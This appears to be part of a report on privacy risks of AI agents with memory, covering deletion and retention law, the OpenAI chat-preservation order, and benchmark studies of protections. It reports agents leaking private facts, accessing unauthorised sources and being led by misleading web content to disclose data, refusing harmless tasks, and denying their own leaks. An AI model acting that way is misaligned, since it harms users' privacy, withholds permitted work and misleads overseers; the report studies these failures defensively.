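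People can also ask for erasure under Article 17, for instance when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for processing it. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A firm whose agents share a graph with outside suppliers therefore needs to know the source of each fact and who received it.

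Data protection law can also apply to trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to erase data it used unlawfully or, in some cases, the model itself.

California's Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to disclose how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they will decide. A business usually has 45 days to carry out a deletion request and must pass the request on to its suppliers, but it can delay deleting data in a backup until it next restores or uses that backup. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it.

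California's deletion right covers only information that a business collected *from* the person making the request. If a firm's agent learned about a client's illness from an employee's screen, the firm could argue that it didn't collect the information from the client. The GDPR's deletion right also covers information about a person that was collected from someone else.

### Laws that require companies to keep data

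Other laws require companies to keep data. In the US, employers must keep payroll records for at least three years, and securities brokers must do the same with their business communications, which could include messages written with an agent. The GDPR and the California act both let companies refuse deletion when they have a legal duty to keep the data, although under the GDPR that duty must come from EU or national law.

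These duties rarely justify keeping every copy. If Marta's firm has to preserve the overtime record, it can keep it in the payroll system. Her agent's summary of how she corrected that record usually isn't the official record, so the firm can delete the summary.

Lawsuits are harder to plan for. Once a US company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data. Companies do this through a litigation hold, which suspends normal deletion. A federal court can penalise a company that loses the data. If Dev threatened to sue over unpaid overtime, memory files recording his late nights could become evidence, and the firm might have to tell Marta not to delete hers.

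Users may not notice that an item they deleted still exists. According to Magic Mirror Security, a software vendor, Microsoft 365 can store Copilot messages in hidden mailbox folders and permanently deletes them only after the retention period set by the user's company ends, typically one to seven days later.

A legal hold requires the company to keep the data, but the company can stop using it. It can move held records to a separate store that agents can't search and only a few authorised people can open. That satisfies the court and still gives the person much of what they wanted from deletion.

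### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

The best-known conflict between deletion and preservation arose from the copyright case The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. The newspaper and other publishers argued that ChatGPT's outputs could show that it had reproduced their articles, and that OpenAI was losing this evidence when it deleted chats.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users, including those on paid personal plans, and many software developers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

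OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people not involved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Someone who deleted a chat that month would have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it.

OpenAI also needed another reason to refuse erasure requests in Europe, because a US court order isn't in itself a legal duty under EU law. The GDPR's exception for data needed in legal claims was the most obvious one, but it is harder to apply to millions of chats that may have no connection to the dispute.

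OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

Stored chats can become evidence in a lawsuit. In the same case, but separately from the dispute over preserving chats, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

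The preservation order ended before Atlas and Computer History launched, so it didn't cover browser memories or Computer History data. But OpenAI's promise not to keep Computer History's event files after processing has an exception for legal requirements. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload* also says that "recent legal developments" may affect how long it keeps data, without naming them. A court could order OpenAI to preserve the event files that reach its servers, and users relying on quick deletion might find out only afterwards.

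## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Limiting what the software collects is the most dependable protection, because no court can order a company to preserve data that was never collected. It also makes an agent with memory less useful. Other protections allow collection but restrict where the data goes, which memories reach the model, or what the agent says. Logs and audits help only after the agent has acted.

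### Limits on what the agent captures

A list of allowed sites protects more than a list of excluded ones, because an exclusion list leaves exposed any site the user forgets to add. If Marta let Computer History cover only her email and the project board, her agent could still write the note to the client, but it would not remember her visits to payroll, the medical portal or the news.

The user would have to approve each new tool before the agent could remember anything from it. The agent could still remember sensitive information from allowed sites, since a client may mention an illness in an email about delivery dates.

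A list that limits recording may not limit what the agent can open. In *GapLeak* (2026), web agents that lacked information they needed searched sources they weren't authorised to use. Misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had gathered. Telling the agents to use only necessary data reduced the disclosures only partly, and they completed fewer tasks. Having the browser itself block a page is safer because the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

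A separate browser profile, with its own cookies, history and saved passwords, is another limit that doesn't rely on the agent. Ukani and colleagues found that the open-source agent Browser Use opens the user's copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so it doesn't load their browsing history or passwords. If Marta signed in only to the project board in such a profile, a hostile page couldn't misuse her payroll session, because that profile wouldn't have one. But she would have to sign in again to every account she wanted the agent to use.

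The new profile can accumulate private data too. In the same 2025 tests, Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director all kept some browser data between sessions by default. ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies, but sites usually use cookies to keep users signed in. Director didn't tell users it kept data and gave them no way to delete it.

An agent can also browse without signing in, as Perplexity's extension did in the UC Davis audit, but then it can't help with private pages. Staying signed out doesn't protect facts the agent already has, such as the details that Claude Computer Use and Director typed into a shoe shop's form.

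A more selective approach is to remove private content from a page before the agent reads it. *Minim* (2026) describes a program on the user's device that scores each element of a page from 0 to 10, once for how sensitive it is and once for how necessary it is for the task. This could let an agent read a delivery date without seeing a security code in a notification beside it. The protection depends on accurate scores, and its developers assume some leakage will remain.

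### Protection for stored memories

Running the model on the user's own device keeps page contents away from the vendor, the company that makes or hosts the agent. Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, only Browser Use could do this, and the other seven required a model on a company's servers. A local model needs a capable computer, and models small enough for a laptop are generally weaker than the best hosted ones.

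Local storage offers less protection, because software can process data on a server and then save the result locally, as Computer History does. The files on Marta's Mac aren't in a central archive, so a break-in at the vendor wouldn't expose them and her colleagues couldn't search them. But Computer History doesn't encrypt them, so malware running under her account could steal them. Her employer's administrators may also be able to read them if the employer manages the Mac.

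Encrypting the whole disk would protect the files if someone stole the laptop while it was switched off. It wouldn't stop malware, because once Marta logs in, the computer decrypts files for the programs she runs. The memory software could instead encrypt its own files and keep the key from other programs. Malware that took control of the agent could still get the contents through it, and the agent could still put a private fact in an email. Encrypting the files this way would also make them harder to inspect. The MacStories reviewer could see exactly what Computer History had written because the files were plain text.

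Keeping a separate memory for each user can protect colleagues from one another, as MixUA's very low leakage between users suggests. Memories from different parts of one person's life may also need to be kept separate. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark called PersistBench, in which models had a median failure rate of 53% on tests for leakage between these parts.

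If Marta kept her agent's health and work memories separate, her test result couldn't appear in a note to a client. But the agent also couldn't schedule meetings around her hospital appointment, and it could still bring a fact from one work conversation into another where it doesn't belong.

### Permission checks before retrieval

Software can check permissions, including the intersection rule for derived data, before a memory reaches the model. In Sangaraju and Vissa's tests, these checks eliminated leaks between departments when the records of sources were complete, but agents had to recalculate more answers.

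*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues for applying the same principle to actions. Separate software would decide whether to allow each action the model proposes. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. The paper does not test this design, but *GapLeak*'s results support it, because agents there exceeded limits set only by instructions.

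Permission checks do little to protect someone using a personal agent. Marta is allowed to see everything in her agent's memory, so a check would let the agent retrieve her test result while it writes to a client. Someone or something still has to decide whether the result belongs in that message.

### Data minimisation by web agents

Data minimisation means using personal information only when a task needs it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether web agents do this. Its 246 tasks ran on working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented conversation or document that mixed useful information with private facts. In one example, an agent that had to approve a colleague's code mentioned another person's upcoming absence in its public comment.

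Without a defence, the agents leaked irrelevant private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks. The researchers added an instruction that explained which information was sensitive and gave worked examples of leaving it out. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of tasks without a leak from 63.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share completed from 45.5% to 41.5%. Across all six models, completion fell by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. The researchers also tried filtering the data beforehand with another model and checking the final output, but neither worked satisfactorily.

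Before the instruction, at least one model leaked in 162 of the 246 tasks, and afterwards in 73. Forum posts accounted for 71 of that drop of 89. On GitLab comments, the number of tasks with a leak rose from 10 to 11 out of 20. A defence can therefore improve the average without helping in some everyday uses.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether it was acceptable to share each private fact. GPT-4o mini answered correctly 89.0% of the time but avoided leaks in only 54.1% of real tasks. *AgentDAM* reports a larger gap for this model and a gap for every other model it compares, but its figures for the agents' behaviour match its task-completion scores, not its privacy scores. By the privacy scores, the two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested. Asking a model about privacy is therefore a poor test of what it will do, and can overestimate or underestimate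 how well it protects private data.

### Choosing what to share from memory

An agent with long-term memory has many more facts to choose from, and the right choice depends on the recipient. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, who had an average of 147 personal attributes each. Models received all of a person's memories and wrote messages to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. An AI model, answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy, had labelled which facts each message needed and which were inappropriate. The researchers scored only the facts that received the same label under all three attitudes.

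The violation rate is the share of personal attributes that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, in five attempts at each of that person's tasks. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1% and included 56.6% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation rate, 69.1%.

With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. These rates are cumulative, so they don't measure the chance that any one message contains a leak. Small risks add up because the agent has to make the right choice every time. For instance, a fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

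The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. One message to a company's benefits office had to mention a divorce, but it also included the court case number. Keeping separate memories for different subjects wouldn't prevent that. Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it leave out more of the necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of necessary facts.

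*CIMemories* tests single messages, but a real recipient can ask follow-up questions. *Loose Lips* (2026) adapts the benchmark to conversations between two agents that both have memories.

#### Results from 2026

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 tasks in an imitation workspace with apps such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Twelve leaked in more than half of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of tasks but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 14.0% of those it attempted. GPT-5.4 also leaked fairly rarely, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks.

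These rates are much higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers' software searched for ordinary-looking requests that made other agents leak private data. The comparisons between agents are more informative, because they show that an agent can be good at office work without being careful about privacy, and that an agent can be careful without constantly refusing requests.

When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. In one of those 6, a user asked it to send a contact the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all 12, including errands involving a vet and a plumber.

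The researchers tried three instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The one that preserved usefulness best required the agent to name the recipient and what was appropriate for that person to know before writing anything. Average leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of tasks with all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

This seems to contradict *CIMemories*, where more privacy made messages less useful. One likely reason is that the strictest instruction in *CIMemories* told the model to leave out anything that might be unnecessary, while this instruction made it work out what the recipient needed. This instruction may also have led GPT-5.4 to attempt tasks it would otherwise have refused. The memories in *CIMemories* were also larger, and its score counted every fact that ever leaked.

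A separate model that edited each finished message did much worse. It reduced leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% of all tasks, but the share of tasks with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter lacked information about what the task needed. The more successful filter in the MemJoin tests by Yang and colleagues had instructions on what each task could reveal. Filters therefore seem to need the same information about the task as the agent has.

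Checks on the text an agent types also miss what it reveals through its actions. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* points out that websites can see an agent's clicks, searches and page visits. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roh and colleagues in which web agents overshared about five times more through actions than through typed text.

Training can help without adding an instruction or filter to every task. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge what information is appropriate to share in each context. After 48 *CIMemories* tasks, its violation rate was below 5%, down from about 26% before training. But later training can undo this protection. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful could start sharing irrelevant private facts, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A vendor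 would therefore need to repeat its privacy tests whenever it updated the model.

### How an agent's replies draw out more information

An agent's replies to its user can also increase the privacy risk, because they affect what the user says next and therefore what enters the agent's memory. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this with 300 simulated users. Each was based on one real respondent's anonymised US census survey record, which supplied 24 attributes such as age, occupation, income, citizenship and disability.

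Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who brought everyday requests to an assistant in 80 sessions of up to ten exchanges each. Four models played the assistant, two commercial (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two with open weights (DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). After each session, the assistant's model added a summary to a lasting record. The record grew in both halves of the experiment, but the assistant could read it during later sessions in only one half.

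After every fifth session, the same model tried to infer all 24 attributes from the record. Leakage here means the share it got right, with less weight on attributes that largely overlap. It measures what someone with the record could learn, even if no outsider ever obtained it.

| Assistant's model | Leakage after 80 sessions, with memory | Leakage after 80 sessions, without memory |
|---|---|---|
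| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

In early sessions, memory sometimes reduced leakage, because users who didn't have to repeat themselves wrote less. With Qwen, this lasted for up to about half of the sessions. Later, leakage was higher with memory, and the gap generally widened. Even without memory, leakage was between 50% and 57%, partly because some attributes are easy to guess, such as whether someone has health insurance, which most people do. The difference between leakage with and without memory is therefore more informative than either total.

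#### A loop between the agent and the user

Suppose a user mentions changing shifts while asking about sleep. In a later session, the assistant offers a meal plan "for your night shifts". The user accepts it and adds a detail about the job, which the assistant also stores. Kaneko and colleagues found that assistants with memory brought up an attribute value from an earlier session in 38.1% of replies. Users revealed specific attribute values in 18.5% of their later messages with memory and 12.1% without it. The rates were almost the same in their opening messages, before the assistant had replied.

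To test whether the loop strengthens itself, the researchers removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. First disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict, which suggests that each mention made further mentions more likely.

None of the users' options protected them well. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and ignoring it leaves the error in the record. Refusing to answer can also be revealing. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model correctly identified more of the uninsured users (41%, up from 27%) but misjudged more of the insured ones (its accuracy for them fell from 90% to 71%).

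#### An instruction compared with filters and anonymising

The researchers then tried to break the loop at different points. In one defence, they instructed the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant could still use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred.

They also tested two filters on users' messages. The direct filter rejected any message that stated an attribute, and the strict filter also rejected messages that hinted at one. Finally, they used software to anonymise either each user message or each summary before storage. The results below are averages for Qwen and DeepSeek. An AI evaluator scored replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and on coherence, meaning how well a reply built on earlier sessions.

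| Approach | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mentioned an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no defence | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Memory with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Memory with the direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Memory with the strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Memory with anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
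| Memory with anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |

The instruction offered the best balance between privacy and quality. It removed the extra leakage memory had caused, kept nearly all of the improvement in quality, and takes almost no effort to add. The strict filter reduced leakage most, but replies became no better than without memory. A real product also couldn't copy the filter exactly, because it relied on knowing each user's true attributes.

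However, the instruction doesn't remove personal details from the record, so someone who stole it could still infer 53% of the attributes, more than with either form of anonymising. A person who mainly fears such a theft might reasonably accept less coherent replies in exchange for anonymised summaries.

A thief could also use a stronger model. Average leakage with memory across all four assistants rose from 59.3% to 66.3% when the researchers gave the records to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 64.8% with Kimi K3. The instruction still brought leakage close to the no-memory level in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, Kimi K3 inferred 58% of attributes from Qwen's records with the instruction, compared with 62% with no defence and 53% without memory.

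Limiting how much memory the assistant read also reduced leakage. In a further test with Mistral Small 4 playing the users, memory added 11 percentage points of leakage for Qwen and 8 for DeepSeek when the assistant read every summary. When it retrieved only the five most relevant summaries, memory added 6 and 3 points, respectively, but replies were somewhat less helpful and coherent.

#### The limits of simulated users

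Simulated users may confirm, correct or refuse at different rates from people, and the model playing them determines what they treat as sensitive. Results were similar with Mistral, so the loop is less likely to be specific to Claude, but both users were still AI models.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions about their own lives. The assistant's memory switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight attributes, yet by the end the model had correctly inferred between three and six of them. For every participant, the model inferred more attributes for the first time with memory on than with it off. For seven people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating.

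The participants confirmed the assistant's mentions in 11% of cases with memory on, compared with 2% for simulated users under similar restrictions, so the simulation may understate how readily people confirm such guesses. The pilot is too small to estimate the size of the effect. It also didn't test the instruction, so all the evidence for that defence comes from simulated users.

### Activity logs and audits

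An activity log can show which pages an agent opened, which memories it used and what it sent. If Marta found a wrong phone number in a message, the log might lead her to the website that planted it. The software should write the log, rather than the agent, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Shahriar and colleagues found this when agents denied their leaks.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend logging the evidence behind each action and the rule that authorised it. They also warn that human review fails when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene. A log can't undo a disclosure, and Yang and colleagues point out that deleting a memory can't either, because the recipient still knows what the agent revealed.

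Logs create their own privacy risk, since a detailed record of an agent's work also records its user's work. An employer could use it to monitor staff. To reduce this risk, the log could store a reference to each memory instead of its text, and delete entries after a short period. Investigators would then have less evidence if someone discovered a problem late.

Audits can find problems that users can't see, as when the UC Davis team intercepted traffic from browser extensions. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) argues that a complete evaluation would cover final answers, messages between agents, memory across sessions, resistance to attacks, usefulness and how much effort the controls require from users. Few existing evaluations cover more than two or three of these. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested agents on 12 realistic tasks with no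 attacker, in areas such as customer support and office work.

### Which protection helps against whom

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), researchers have done more to demonstrate leaks than to enforce limits on memory. The table reflects that imbalance. E marks an entry based on an experiment or audit, and D marks one based on reasoning about the design. A protection marked E had an effect in tests but did not necessarily stop every leak.

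| Protection | Outsiders | Colleagues | Employers | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed sites | Less to leak (D) | Less to share (D) | Helps if the employee controls the list (D) | Less to collect (D) |
| Separate browser profile | Fewer accounts to attack (D) | Little effect (D) | Little effect on a managed computer (D) | Less to collect (D) |
| Logged-out browsing | No accounts to attack (D) | Keeps private pages out of shared memory (D) | Little effect on a managed computer (D) | Receives only public pages (E) |
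| Local processing | No central archive, but malware can read local files (D) | Helps unless the files are shared (D) | Little effect on a managed computer (D) | Receives less data (D) |
| Encrypted memory files | Helps against theft and some malware (D) | Helps on a shared computer (D) | Depends on who holds the key (D) | Helps only if the vendor has no key (D) |
| Separate memory for each user | Limits a leak to one person's data (D) | Helps (E) | No effect if the employer can open every memory (D) | No effect (D) |
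| Permission checks before retrieval | Helps if outsiders can query the agent (D) | Helps (E) | Little effect if the employer sets the permissions (D) | No effect (D) |
| Instruction to limit what the agent says | Helps (E) | Helps (E) | Helps with messages, not with stored files (D) | Slightly less to infer from the record (E) |
| Anonymised summaries | Less to infer from a stolen record (E) | Helps if they can read the record (D) | Helps if they can read the record (D) | Less to infer from the record (E) |
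| Filter that knows the task | Helps (E) | Helps with messages (D) | Helps with messages, not with stored files (D) | No effect (D) |
| Activity logs | Help trace a leak afterwards (D) | Help trace a leak afterwards (D) | May increase monitoring (D) | Another record to protect (D) |
| Independent audits | Can find weaknesses (E) | Can find permission failures (E) | Can check how staff data is used (D) | Can reveal excessive collection (E) |
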